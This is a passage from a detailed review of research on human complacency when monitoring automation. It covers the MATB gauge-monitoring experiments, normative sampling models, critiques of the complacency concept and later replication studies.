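Prinzel adds that, in the variable condition, starting with high or low reliability made no significant difference. This fits the hypothesis, because the software is equally inconsistent in both cases, but the sample size limits this finding too.

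### How soon the difference appeared

The 1992 report found a significant difference between the constant and variable groups in all 12 blocks except the first. According to the abstract of the 1993 article, the difference appeared "after about 20 min under automation control". These may be the same result, since block 2 ends at 20 minutes. But if the phrase means that the groups first differed in block 3, the effect began one block later than in the report.

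The difference between the two times matters for the explanation. In the variable condition, the automation's reliability first changed after ten minutes. If participants in that condition were already ahead in block 2, a single change was enough to produce their advantage, even though the software became more reliable for half of them. The researchers had predicted that the groups would separate more slowly.

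Block 1 also provides a check on the groups, because the constant and variable conditions are identical until reliability first changes. Any difference between the groups in block 1 must therefore come from chance or from the people in them.

The report compares the groups with an F ratio, which divides the variation between groups by the variation expected from chance. If the groups don't differ, the ratio should be about 1. It was 2.67 in block 1, which is not significant, but the report describes an early advantage for the variable group. That group may have included people who were slightly better at monitoring from the start. This could explain only part of the later result, because the gap grew and the ratio was at least 8.99 in every block after the first.

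### After the automation stopped

In blocks 11 and 12, the software no longer corrected any faults, so participants did all three tasks manually, as they had during practice. Both groups had detected gauge faults at similar, high rates during practice. The constant-reliability group now caught a larger share of faults than in the earlier automated blocks, but still a smaller share than the variable-reliability group.

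The improvement shows that people could see at least some of the faults they had missed earlier. Parasuraman and colleagues attributed the remaining gap to complacency. If people formed an impression of the software early and held on to it, that would explain why they were slow to adjust.

Two simpler explanations are possible. First, some participants may have kept relying on the automation after it stopped working. The report doesn't mention telling them that it had stopped, and the only sign on the gauge display was that the red light no longer came on. Second, the variable group had had more practice at responding to faults. If the variable group caught 80 percent of its automation failures and the constant group caught 30 percent, the average participant had corrected 36 faults in the variable group and about 14 in the constant group.

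In the other experiment in the same report, software took over a task for ten minutes at a time, and participants did not perform significantly worse after taking it back. This gives some reason to doubt that automation had simply weakened people's skills. However, the automated periods were much shorter in that experiment, and participants presumably knew when they had to do the task themselves again.

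### Scoring the person and the software together

An aircraft's safety depends on whether either the person or the software deals with a fault, so the researchers also calculated a combined score for the two, as Thackray and Touchstone had done. The idea of treating them as a team is older than the battery, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* traces it to work by Pollack and Madans in 1964.

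The software handles a share of the faults equal to its reliability. The person then catches some of the rest:

Combined score = reliability + (1 − reliability) × detection rate

Suppose that one person catches 30 percent of failures and another catches 80 percent. These values are only illustrations, but they are useful for showing how the score behaves:

| Automation reliability | Combined score at 30% detection | Combined score at 80% detection | Difference in points |
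|---|---|---|---|
| 87.5% | 91.25% | 97.5% | 6.25 |
| 56.25% | 69.4% | 91.25% | 21.9 |
| Automation off | 30% | 80% | 50 |

At 87.5 percent reliability, the first line gives 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.30 = 0.9125 for the weaker monitor and 0.875 + 0.125 × 0.80 = 0.975 for the stronger one. In a block of 16 faults, the weaker monitor leaves an average of 1.4 uncorrected and the stronger one 0.4. An employer who looked only at this score would see little difference between them. With the automation off, the combined score equals the detection rate, and the averages rise to 11.2 and 3.2 uncorrected faults per block.

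The difference between two monitors equals (1 − reliability) times the difference in their detection rates. More reliable software therefore makes poor monitoring harder to notice, but no less harmful when the software fails. At 99 percent reliability, the same two people would differ by half a percentage point.

The table probably exaggerates the loss after a breakdown, since it assumes that the weaker monitor doesn't improve, and the constant group did improve in the experiment. Even so, the 1992 report found that the variable group's combined score was higher throughout and that its advantage was greatest after the automation stopped, as the formula predicts.

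The formula can also show whether the automation helped. Suppose a person doing all three tasks by hand would catch 90 percent of gauge faults. With software that is 56.25 percent reliable, the person has to catch about 77 percent of its failures for the combined score to reach 90 percent. At 30 percent detection, the person and the software together do much worse than the person would alone. With software that is 87.5 percent reliable, the person has to catch only 20 percent of its failures to reach the same 90 percent.

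This comparison leaves out how automating one task can benefit the others. In the report's other experiment, people steered significantly better when software took over the gauges or the fuel. The combined score also weights every fault equally and omits false alarms and how long each fault lasts before someone corrects it.

### When the gauges were the only task

The second 1993 experiment kept the imperfect automation but removed the steering and fuel management tasks. It had 16 participants, given a total of 40 across both experiments and 24 in the first. Parasuraman and colleagues reported that these participants detected failures very efficiently and that variations in the software's reliability made no difference.

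Together with the manual results, this gives the following pattern:

| Who handles the gauges | Gauges only | Gauges with steering and fuel |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Above 93% in the 1992 calibration | High in practice |
| Software with variable reliability | Very efficient | Above 80% after block 4 |
| Software with constant reliability | Very efficient | Persistently low |

People were poor at detecting failures only when they had other tasks to do and the software's reliability stayed constant. Those who watched only the gauges caught the failures even when reliability was constant. People with three tasks did well when they handled the gauges themselves or when the software's reliability varied.

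The report's other experiment makes it less likely that the extra work alone caused the missed failures. When people monitored the gauges by hand, they reacted faster if software took over their steering or fuel management, and the improvement in their accuracy was close to significant. But the gain in accuracy from automatic steering faded over the four rounds, as people who also had to steer learned with practice to keep up with the gauges. The detection rate of the participants with constant automation remained low over 100 minutes of practice.

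The second experiment fits poorly with one part of Langer's account. She listed both very high and very low workload among the conditions for premature commitment, so people with very little to do should also be at risk. The participants watched four gauges while software corrected most of the faults, which is a routine, repetitive job with long idle stretches, yet they did very well. The job may not have been undemanding enough to count as an extreme, but the evidence from the battery supports only her claim about high workload.

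The contrast between the two experiments also has limits. If people catch nearly every failure, reliability can have little effect on their scores. Participants with constant reliability may have trusted the software just as much as those in the first experiment, but caught the failures because they had nothing else to look at. The researchers also removed steering and fuel management together, so the result doesn't show which did more harm. Participants with only one task also can't follow an instruction to focus on the others.

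Parasuraman later gave more weight to attention. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. On this view, believing the software is reliable does little harm until the person has something else to attend to. They found complacency in both novices and experts, and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it.

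### Rival explanations

The 1992 report claimed to give the first evidence "unconfounded by other factors" of how complacency affects performance. It considered and rejected five other explanations for the difference in results between constant and variable reliability, some on stronger grounds than others.

People can often be more accurate by taking longer, so the variable group might have caught more failures by responding more slowly. The researchers found no difference in reaction time, which counts against this explanation. Reaction time is not a very sensitive measure here, though, because it covers only failures that participants caught, and every failure cleared itself after ten seconds.

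The groups might also have differed in ability. The researchers cited similar detection rates during practice as evidence against this, but both rates were high, and a test on which almost everyone does well is poor at separating good monitors from average ones. Random assignment, which Prinzel reports, is a better safeguard, but with about 12 people in each condition, sizeable differences could still arise by chance. The block 1 result suggests there may have been one.

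A third possibility is that people detect more failures when failures are more frequent. To rule this out, the researchers relied on the lack of a difference between the two constant subgroups, which is weak evidence because the subgroups were so small. The balanced design is stronger evidence, since both conditions had the same number of failures on average.

The variable group might have neglected its other tasks to watch the gauges. The researchers found no significant differences in steering or fuel management and concluded that participants had not shifted resources away from either task, but the results don't establish this. Fuel scores vary so much between people that a modest decline would be hard to detect, and participants can usually leave the tanks alone for half a minute without harm. They could have looked at the gauges much more often with little effect on either score.

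The researchers' explanation holds only if the variable group watched the gauges more closely than the constant group did. If the extra attention didn't worsen performance on the other tasks, the constant group had time to spare and didn't use it, which supports the view that they were complacent rather than too busy. Eye-movement recordings would have shown how often each group looked at the gauges, but the report contains none.

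Finally, the researchers ruled out any influence from the experimenter because all participants had received the same instructions. Identical instructions remove the most obvious source of bias, but not smaller ones, such as encouragement from an experimenter who knew which condition a participant was in. The researchers didn't report whether the experimenters knew the participants' conditions.

The report does not address the possibility that the variable group was more willing to press a key. A participant who responds to every doubtful pointer will catch more failures without seeing them any better. Comparing false alarm rates would test this, but the report gives none for this experiment. Pressing a key by mistake also carried little penalty, since the keys did nothing while the software was correcting a fault.

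The larger gap is that premature cognitive commitment is a claim about what people come to believe, but the 1992 report describes no measure of what participants believed about the software. The researchers inferred the attitude from the missed failures. The results fit the hypothesis, but they would also fit other explanations in which consistency matters. For example, a change in reliability might draw people's attention and lead them to check the gauges again for a while, whatever they had concluded about the software.

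Complacency may instead develop through gradual learning. In *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, Farrell and Lewandowsky noted that researchers understood well when complacency occurs but lacked a strong psychological theory of it. They built a connectionist computer model, in which a network of simple linked units learns as experience strengthens or weakens the links. In an explanation of this kind, the tendency to respond to the gauges could weaken a little each time the software deals with a fault, without the person having to make an early judgement and then fail to reconsider it.

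The experimenters could have helped to separate these accounts by asking participants after each block how many faults they thought the software had missed. If Langer's idea is right, participants whose software had constant reliability should settle on an estimate early and keep it, even as they catch more failures. If they are learning gradually, their estimates and detection rates should both change step by step. The estimates would also help to assess a separate objection, that participants who checked the gauges only occasionally may have been making sensible use of their time.

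## Whether a missed failure shows complacency

A detection rate shows how many failures people missed. A researcher who calls those people complacent is also claiming that they watched the software too little, but the battery doesn't record where anyone looked.

Parasuraman and Manzey set out what the claim requires in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, restate their three criteria:

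1. A person is monitoring an automated system.
2. The person monitors it less often than is optimal, or less often than some normative rate.
3. Performance suffers as a result.

In the battery, the experimenter assigns the participant to monitor, and the detection rate measures the loss of performance. It doesn't show how often the participant looked at the gauges or how often they should have looked. It also can't show that too little looking caused the loss, because someone may look often enough and miss failures for another reason.

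### Why an ideal monitor misses failures

In 2000, the psychologist Neville Moray and the engineer Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed signals, and Moray returned to the point in 2003. A person monitoring several displays can't watch them all at once. It makes sense to check a display that rarely shows a problem less often, because most checks would reveal nothing and the time is better spent elsewhere. Even well-timed checks can miss a fault that begins and ends between them.

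Bagheri and Jamieson write in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* that complacency implies looking too rarely, not missing signals. To establish complacency, a researcher needs a normative sampling rate, the rate at which an ideal monitor would look. Moray also allowed for the opposite error, "sceptical" monitoring, in which people look more often than they need to.

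Suppose a gauge failure stays visible for 10 seconds, it can begin at any moment, and anyone who looks will recognise it. A person who glances briefly at the gauges every 12 seconds catches 10/12 of the failures, or about 83 percent, while someone who glances every 30 seconds catches 10/30, or about 33 percent.

It is tempting to call the person with the lower score complacent, but that depends on what the glances cost. As long as glances are at least 10 seconds apart, each one can reveal only a failure that began in the previous 10 seconds. The chance of finding one depends on the automation's reliability. With 16 faults in a ten-minute block, as in the Catholic University experiments, the averages are:

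| Automation reliability | Failures per block | Glances needed to catch one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 56.25% | 7 | About 9 |
| 87.5% | 2 | 30 |
| 99% | 0.16 | 375 |

If every glance takes away one second of good steering, catching a failure at 87.5 percent reliability means losing 30 seconds of steering. Someone who values a caught failure more than that should glance every 10 seconds, which catches every failure, and someone who values it less shouldn't look at the gauges at all. On these assumptions, the people who glance every 12 and every 30 seconds are either both looking too rarely or both looking too often, despite their very different scores.

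The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that every glance harms steering equally. Frequent glances probably do more harm each, because the circle has less time to return to the centre between them, so the best interval may lie between the two extremes. Either way, nobody can calculate the best interval without knowing how much steering accuracy is worth giving up to catch a failure, and the battery doesn't specify this.

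### Calculating how often to look

Bagheri and Jamieson, at the University of Toronto, tried to supply the missing standard. They assumed that a person can look at only one window at a time and that each look lasts a second. If x, y and z are the numbers of looks per second at the gauges, the tracking window and the fuel window, then:

x + y + z ≤ 1

They gave each task a score between 0 and 1. The gauge score is the share of automation failures that the person misses. The tracking score is the share of time that the circle spends outside the rectangle, and the fuel score is the share of time that the levels are outside the 2,000 to 3,000 gallon range. The best strategy has the lowest total score.

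To find out how each cost changes with the rate of looking, researchers had people look at a single window to the beat of a metronome and fitted a curve to the results. The total cost was lowest when people looked at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the circle every 1.5 seconds and the fuel every 8.5 seconds.

At that rate, a person looks at least twice during every 10-second failure. Bagheri and Jamieson calculated that someone following this strategy could perform almost perfectly on all three tasks. If they are right, Moray and Inagaki's objection is much weaker for the battery, because an ideal monitor would miss very few failures there, even though it may miss some in a cockpit with hundreds of instruments.

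This answer depends heavily on how the model weights missed failures. The best rate of looking was almost the same at both levels of reliability, 0.232 looks per second for the more reliable software and 0.228 for the less reliable. The model penalizes the share of failures missed, so missing one failure out of two counts as much as missing half of seven. If every missed failure carried the same penalty, the best rate would be lower for the more reliable software, as in the table above. The model therefore leaves out much of the effect of reliability that Moray and Inagaki based their argument on.

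Giving the three tasks equal weight is also questionable. It matches the instructions Bagheri and Jamieson report for their participants, but the Catholic University researchers told people to put steering and fuel first. A model of the Catholic University experiment should give the gauges less weight, and the best strategy would then probably be to look at them less often.

Bagheri and Jamieson meant the optimum as a reference for comparing strategies. They did not expect anyone to reach it, because people have to look away from the screen to use the keyboard. They also acknowledged that people don't look at regular intervals, especially at the fuel, which needs more attention as it nears a limit. The curves are based on only five operators for tracking and three for fuel.

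### Measuring where people look

A standard for monitoring is useful only if researchers know how often people look at the gauges. Bagheri and Jamieson applied theirs to eye movements they had recorded while repeating the 1993 experiment with 24 participants. Participants whose software stayed at 87.5 percent reliability looked at the gauges significantly less than the other groups, and their monitoring was significantly worse than the optimum. The monitoring of participants with variable reliability did not differ significantly from the optimum. Eye movements that fall short of the optimum are much better evidence of complacency than a low detection rate.

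The eye movements also make it harder to judge whether people were complacent. In every condition, people tended to look at the circle less than was optimal under the model and at the fuel more, so a departure from the overall optimum doesn't identify complacent people. In the group with constantly high reliability, monitoring got worse over the first three blocks and then improved. By block 8 this group was watching the gauges about as efficiently as everyone else, but still caught fewer failures.

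Bagheri and Jamieson took the improvement as evidence against complacency, which other researchers expect to grow the longer people work with reliable software. But Parasuraman and Manzey's criteria don't require it to grow. If people look too rarely in the first half hour and miss failures because of it, they meet all three criteria, even if they improve later.

In the later blocks, looking less often no longer accounts for the misses. Some of these participants may have looked at a faulty pointer without recognising the fault. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, call this "looking-but-not-seeing". They distinguish it from checking too little, and from noticing contradictory information but discounting it. Only checking too little fits the definition of complacency as infrequent monitoring.

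It is easy to look at one of the battery's gauges and miss a fault, because the shifted pointer spends part of each swing within the normal range. Suppose a person notices a fault in only 60 percent of glances. Someone who glances every 18 seconds then catches 10/18 × 0.6, or 33 percent, of 10-second failures. Someone who glances every 30 seconds and recognises every fault catches the same percentage, despite looking at the gauges less often.

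Manzey and colleagues avoided some of these problems by using a different simulation, AutoCAMS, in which participants supervise the life-support system of a space capsule. When something breaks, a software aid offers a diagnosis. The readings needed to check it are hidden, and a mouse click reveals each one for 10 seconds, so the program can log every check. For most faults, two to four particular readings are enough to verify the diagnosis. Researchers can therefore judge whether a participant checked enough without having to decide how important one task is relative to another.

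In earlier experiments with this simulation, between 21 and 75 percent of participants accepted a wrong diagnosis. Most had not checked it properly, but a minority had opened all the necessary readings and still accepted it. If the researchers had recorded only the wrong decisions, they might have called everyone who accepted the diagnosis complacent.

### Manual performance as a standard

Researchers who can't calculate an optimum can compare how well people detect faults when using automation with how well they, or others, detect them when doing the same tasks by hand. If people catch 90 percent of gauge faults manually and 40 percent of the faults that the software misses, something about the automated condition has made detection worse. Merritt and colleagues cite an experiment in which people caught more failures when the software was less reliable, but still did worse than people working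 manually.

Without assuming anything about the value of a glance, this comparison shows that people could have seen the faults, but not that they should have kept looking as often as before. Automating the gauges is meant to let people attend to something else, and a person who still watched them as closely would gain little from the software.

Parasuraman and Manzey accept part of this point. They describe complacency as a shift of attention from the automated task to the manual ones, and recognise that this shift may be rational when the automation is very reliable. This removes most of the blame from the word "complacency", but is in tension with their second criterion. If a strategy is the best way to divide attention among all the tasks, it can't also be suboptimal. It can only involve checking the gauges less often than would be best if they were all that mattered. Researchers have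 to state which standard they use, since the same person can meet one and fail the other.

### Other reasons for missing failures

Even people who look less often over time may not be responding to the automation. They may instead show a vigilance decrement, in which people detect fewer signals the longer they watch, whether or not software is involved. Detection should then decline during a session and recover after a break, so a researcher using the battery can check whether it improves at the start of each new session. The 1993 results count against vigilance as the whole explanation, because people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, even though their condition was the most like an ordinary vigilance task.

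Instructions can have a similar effect. Participants who rarely look at the gauges because the experimenter told them to put steering and fuel first should hardly be called complacent. If the instructions halve the value of catching a failure, a glance must be twice as likely to reveal one to be worth taking.

The rarity of failures is harder to separate from the effect of automation. Someone who follows Bagheri and Jamieson's optimum looks at the gauges about 140 times in a ten-minute block. At 87.5 percent reliability, that person can find at most two failures, compared with seven at 56.25 percent. Bagheri and Jamieson cite a 1963 argument by Jerison and Wing that detecting a signal reinforces the habit of looking for it. On this account, people look less because they rarely find a failure, and they would also look less at an unautomated gauge that rarely failed.

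More realistic automation makes it harder to tell whether a missed failure shows complacency. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied how reliability, display complexity, trust and experience affected monitoring while people also flew a simulated aircraft by hand. Monitoring declined as people gained experience with the system. This could be because they grew more confident in it, or because so many of their checks had found nothing wrong.

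A manual control condition can help test for complacency if it has as few faults as the automated condition has failures. Ordinary manual practice has 16 faults per block, so comparing it with a block of two automation failures changes both who handles the gauges and how often people have something to find. If people working by hand with only two faults per block miss just as many, the researcher doesn't need complacency to explain the misses.

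Finally, some people need more evidence than others before they press a key. Signal detection theory, the standard account of how people distinguish signals from noise, separates this response bias from sensitivity, the ability to tell a faulty reading from a normal one. Suppose one participant presses the key on 80 percent of glances at a faulty pointer and 5 percent of glances at a normal one. A more cautious participant with the same sensitivity might press it on 50 percent of glances at a faulty pointer and less than 1 percent of glances at a normal one. Over 140 glances at normal pointers, the first participant would make about seven unnecessary presses and the second about one. If researchers count only the detected failures, the first participant appears to be a much better monitor.

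Caution about responding also makes some sense on this display. At 87.5 percent reliability, the software corrects 14 faults per block in four seconds each, while the two failures last up to 10 seconds each. The pointers are therefore outside their normal pattern for up to 76 seconds per block, and the software is already correcting the fault for 56 of those seconds. A participant who sees a strange pointer and doesn't check the red light has good reason to expect the software to correct it.

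### The charge that complacency explains nothing

Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel raised a more basic objection in *Human factors and folk models* (2004), using complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argued that folk models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large idea into parts researchers can measure. They also thought these models can't be proved wrong, and that people easily extend them to situations they were never meant to cover.

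The reasoning is plainly circular when the missed failure is the only evidence of complacency. The investigator infers that the pilot was complacent from the miss, then uses complacency to explain it. Merritt and colleagues, who defend the concept, also find it "somewhat circular" to infer complacency only from an error.

Accident reports contain examples of the wider use of "complacency" that Dekker and Hollnagel criticised. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, discusses a review of accidents and near misses among British railway track workers, in which investigators classified 75 percent of the cases under "complacency and over familiarity", more than under any other factor. In a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back along an open line in the morning without trouble and assumed that they could do so again after lunch. They misjudged a risk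 because they had got away with it before, but they weren't monitoring automation. Complacency becomes a very broad explanation if it covers both this team and a student watching gauges.

Calling a missed failure complacency can also shift responsibility from the designer to the operator. Aerossurance quotes Moray and Inagaki's warning that apparently complacent behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design". The battery is a good example because its red warning light stays off just when the participant has to act. If an aircraft had that display, an investigator would have as much reason to question the display's design as the pilot's monitoring.

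The case for keeping the concept of complacency is strongest when researchers define it by how people divide their attention. Parasuraman and Manzey's account makes testable predictions. If participants who only watched the gauges had missed as many failures as those with three tasks, that result would have counted against the account.

There is also at least one detailed proposal for what produces the effect. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* reproduces the basic pattern of missed failures, the effects of variable reliability and task complexity, and the effect of periodically handing control back to the operator. The model answers the complaint that nobody has broken complacency down into smaller processes, though reproducing known results doesn't prove that people learn the same way the model does.

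Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, defend such ideas on more practical grounds. They note that states such as workload, trust and vigilance are hard to define and measure, and remain controversial, but have been useful in engineering models that predict how people and machines perform together. That is a reason to keep using complacency as a name for a pattern of behaviour, but not to treat it as the cause. Saying that operators missed a failure because they were complacent is informative only if the speaker can add how often they looked, how often they should have looked, and what drew their attention away.

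### What a study has to record

To support that fuller statement, a study on the battery needs several kinds of data besides the detection rate:

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The time and length of every look at the gauges | Whether people looked less often |
| Which looks fell on a gauge during a failure | Whether people looked but didn't recognise the fault |
| Every key press when nothing was wrong | Whether some people were just more willing to respond |
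| Tracking and fuel scores for the same blocks | What people gained by looking elsewhere |
| Manual performance with equally rare faults | Whether the automation made a difference |
| The exact instructions and any rewards | How often people should have looked |

Eye tracking also makes false alarms on the gauges easier to score, because a researcher can calculate how often a look at a normal gauge led to a key press. A cheaper option is to hide the gauges until the participant presses a key, much as AutoCAMS hides its readings. But each look then takes more effort, so people may check less often than they would on an ordinary screen.

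Questionnaires can't replace these records, partly because ratings of trust don't reliably predict how much people depend on the software. Merritt and colleagues tested their complacency questionnaire by asking 475 people how often they would check automation in imaginary situations. The researchers acknowledged that measurements of actual monitoring, such as eye tracking, would be stronger evidence.

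The normative rate is the hardest to establish, but an experimenter can set it in advance by paying participants for performance and telling them how often the software fails. Knowing the failure rate may change how people form an impression of the software, so this design is better for testing whether they look often enough than for testing how complacency develops.

Suppose that participants earn one cent for every second the circle stays inside the rectangle and 50 cents for every failure they catch, and that each glance at the gauges takes one second away from steering. At 87.5 percent reliability, participants earn an average of 1.7 cents from a glance and lose one cent from steering, so they should look every 10 seconds. At 99 percent, they earn about 0.13 cents from a glance, less than the cent they lose. A participant who looks every 30 seconds would catch a third of the failures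 in both cases, but would be complacent with the 87.5 percent software and too cautious with the 99 percent software.

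## What later studies on the battery found

The 1993 experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues left three claims for later studies to test: that people who monitor the automation while doing other tasks catch more failures when its reliability varies than when it stays constant, that they catch about as many whether constant reliability is high or low, and that people who only have to watch the gauges do very well.

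Most later studies on the battery changed one element of that design, such as the position of the gauges or the length of training. Few recorded eye movements, so most show how many failures people missed but not how closely they watched.

### One failure in half an hour

Even the more reliable software in the 1993 study missed two faults every ten minutes. *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* tested whether people would still miss a failure if it was the only one in a 30-minute session. Participants did a simple monitoring task, a complex one on its own, or the complex one together with other tasks.

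In the condition with several tasks, more participants caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. The 1993 result therefore doesn't depend on software that fails every few minutes. With the complex task alone, participants caught the failure equally well early and late, much like the 1993 participants who had only the gauges to watch.

Detection also declined in the simple task, although these participants had nothing else to attend to. This looks like an ordinary vigilance decrement, so competition from other tasks can't be the only reason people miss a rare failure.

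### Gauges in the middle of the screen

In the standard layout, the automatic gauges are to one side of the tasks that people do by hand, so participants might miss failures just because the pointers are too far from where they are looking. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) tested this in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* by moving the gauges to the centre of the screen.

Twelve non-pilots steered and managed fuel in four 30-minute sessions over two days. The software was always 87.5 percent reliable for six of them and alternated between 87.5 and 56.25 percent for the other six. As in 1993, the software stopped correcting faults for the last 20 minutes. Again, only the group with constant reliability monitored poorly. The researchers found no sign that anyone had sacrificed one task for another, or accuracy for speed.

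Distance on the screen is therefore not the whole explanation. The study can't show whether central gauges helped a little, because both groups had them and differed only in reliability. People can also stare at a circle and overlook a pointer beside it. Singh's group later described the problem as a failure of attention, not of visual scanning, but only eye tracking could have distinguished the two.

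### More training

Practice seems an obvious remedy. Indramani Singh, who had co-written the 1993 paper, tested it with colleagues at Banaras Hindu University in Varanasi, India. Singh, Singh and Saha (2007), in *Monitoring Performance and Mental Workload in an Automated System*, gave 80 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training with the automatic gauges. Participants also had to steer and manage fuel, both in training and in the hour-long test that followed. The reliability levels were the same as in the 1997 study. The detection rates were:

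| Training with automation | Constant reliability | Variable reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 39.2% | 59.0% |
| 60 minutes | 42.5% | 59.2% |

Doubling the training had no significant effect on detection, though it made reactions faster. Detection fell by 23 to 40 percent across the blocks when the automation's reliability was constant, but by only about 5 percent when it varied.

The participants with variable reliability still caught only six in ten failures, whereas their counterparts in 1993 soon caught more than eight in ten. They also made more false alarms than the participants with constant reliability. A greater readiness to press a key may therefore explain part of the difference between the two groups, a possibility that was not ruled out in the 1992 report. But the extra false alarms could also come from looking at the gauges more often, which gives people more chances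 to press a key by mistake.

A bigger problem is that the two groups did not face the same number of automation failures. The 1993 design had balanced the numbers, but in the 1997 and 2007 studies everyone in the constant group had high-reliability automation. Over the hour in the 2007 study, the constant group faced 12 failures and the variable group 27. The constant group's failures were both rarer and more regular, and either difference could have made that group look less often.

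*Multi-Task Performance in Computer-Aided Systems* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2008) reviews the group's other attempts to improve failure detection. Extending manual practice from 30 to 60 minutes did not reduce missed failures, and giving participants feedback on their performance did not affect detection. As the review describes it, the training consisted of practice at the tasks, so the results do not show whether teaching people how often to look at the gauges would help.

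In the 2007 study, workload ratings fell between the start and the end of the test, and Singh and colleagues took this as support for the idea that automation reduces workload. Every participant had the automation, so the fall could just as well have come from practice. The size of the fall is also doubtful, because higher ratings on the performance scale meant that people were more satisfied with their own work, but the researchers counted them as higher workload. The average on that scale rose from 60 to 76. With the scale reversed, overall workload would fall by about 7.5 points instead of just over 2.

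### Whether the level of reliability matters

The 1993 comparison of high and low constant reliability probably had only six people at each level. Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a much larger test with 120 non-pilots at low, moderate or high constant reliability, or 40 per level if they were divided evenly. Participants had again trained with the automation for 30 or 60 minutes. High reliability increased complacency, which the researchers defined as an inability to detect an automation malfunction. By that definition, the result is about missed failures and doesn't show where people looked.

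Ferraro, Clark and colleagues (2018), in *Effects Of Automation Reliability And Trust On System Monitoring Performance*, compared software that was 50 percent reliable with software that was 90 percent reliable over three 30-minute trials. People monitored the more reliable software worse, and their trust in it appeared to have little effect on how well they monitored it.

Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, in *Operators’ Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, used a milder form of automation. A red alert appeared when one of the gauges went wrong, but the participant still had to find the faulty gauge and press its key. An automation failure was a fault without an alert. The researchers assigned 65 engineering students to four levels of alarm reliability or to manual work, with 13 in each group, for three ten-minute blocks:

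| Alarm reliability | Missing alerts per block | Faults without an alert that students caught |
|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 5 | 75% (146 of 195) |
| 75% | 4 | 71% (110 of 156) |
| 87.5% | 2 | 58% (45 of 78) |
| 93.75% | 1 | 51% (20 of 39) |

Detection fell steadily as the alarm became more reliable, but the differences were not statistically significant. Each student in the group with the most reliable alarm had only three missing alerts to detect during the experiment, so noticing one by chance could raise a score by 33 percentage points.

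The eye movements were more conclusive. Students with either of the two most reliable alarms spent less time looking at the gauges and more time looking at the circle. Students with the least reliable alarm watched the gauges about as much as the manual group did. These students steered best in the first block, but their steering then got worse while everyone else's improved.

Onnasch and colleagues considered it appropriate for people with a better alarm to look less often. Students and alarms together caught more faults than the manual group did, and by the third block the four alarm groups no longer differed on this combined score. The students with the best alarms underestimated their reliability, guessing 80 percent when it was 87.5 and 87 percent when it was 93.75. These students might seem complacent if judged only by the last column of the table.

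Ferraro and Mouloua (2020) found no difference in system monitoring between three levels of automation reliability. Their participants also had to respond to spoken radio messages, and those with the most reliable automation answered faster and more often. One explanation is that these participants had more attention to spare for the messages. The 1993 experiment had no radio task, so it could not have shown such a benefit. Ferraro, Christy and Mouloua (2017), in *Impact Of Auditory Interference On Automated Task Monitoring And Workload*, combined three reliability levels with an auditory distractor and concluded only that distraction could affect accuracy.

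### Giving the gauges back for a while

People who stop checking because the software has done the job for so long might regain the habit by doing it themselves for a few minutes. The 2008 review by Singh and colleagues describes a 1993 test of this idea by Mouloua, Parasuraman and Molloy. The software was 87.5 percent reliable throughout. After 40 minutes, one group monitored the gauges by hand for ten minutes, then returned to automation for another 40. In a second group, only people who had caught fewer than 55 percent of failures had to do this. A tone and an on-screen message announced each change 30 seconds in advance.

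Detection rose after the manual period, by 21.8 percent in the first group and 21.4 percent in the second. The first group improved about as much as the second even though it included everyone, whatever their score. This suggests that the second group's gain was not just the improvement expected of people selected for a low score, some of whom were unlucky the first time. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) also reported, in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, that both ways of scheduling the manual period improved monitoring.

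Another experiment in the review tested US pilots, who had shown the same weakness at monitoring automation as non-pilots. The pilots twice took back manual control of the gauge task, and their detection rate afterwards was 29 percent higher than before.

Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, tested shorter periods of manual control. Fifty-four undergraduates worked for four 25-minute sessions with software that was 30, 60 or 90 percent reliable. Half of them monitored the gauges manually for five minutes at a time, after about 20 minutes of automation. They caught more faults and reacted faster during the manual periods, but the improvement did not last once the automation resumed.

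Five minutes may be too short. With only nine people in each combination of group and reliability, Jones could also have missed a modest lasting benefit. The improvement during manual control is less interesting, since people solely responsible for the gauges have an obvious reason to watch them.

### When the operator controls the switch

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when the automation was on. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, left the choice to 17 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,200 flight hours. Each did four trials of about five minutes on the US Army's version of the battery, two with automation set to 70 percent reliability and two at 90 percent. They could switch on the automation for any task through the VOGL panel, on their own initiative or when the panel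 prompted them.

With 17 aviators and four trials each, there were 68 occasions on which an aviator could hand over a given task unprompted:

| Task | Trials in which aviators handed it over unprompted |
|---|---|
| Resource management | 59 of 68 |
| Tracking | 51 of 68 |
| Communications | 25 of 68 |
| System monitoring | 24 of 68 |

Most monitoring experiments on the battery automate system monitoring, the task these aviators were least inclined to hand over to automation. In the Army's version, that task consists only of lights, so it may have seemed too easy to be worth automating.

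The aviators used the automation about equally at 70 and 90 percent reliability. Ranes and colleagues suggest that both levels were good enough for them, but the aviators may also not have noticed the difference. With a ten-second timeout, the software in this version waits three seconds before responding to a light at 70 percent reliability and one second at 90 percent. That two-second difference is easy to overlook in a five-minute trial with three other tasks.

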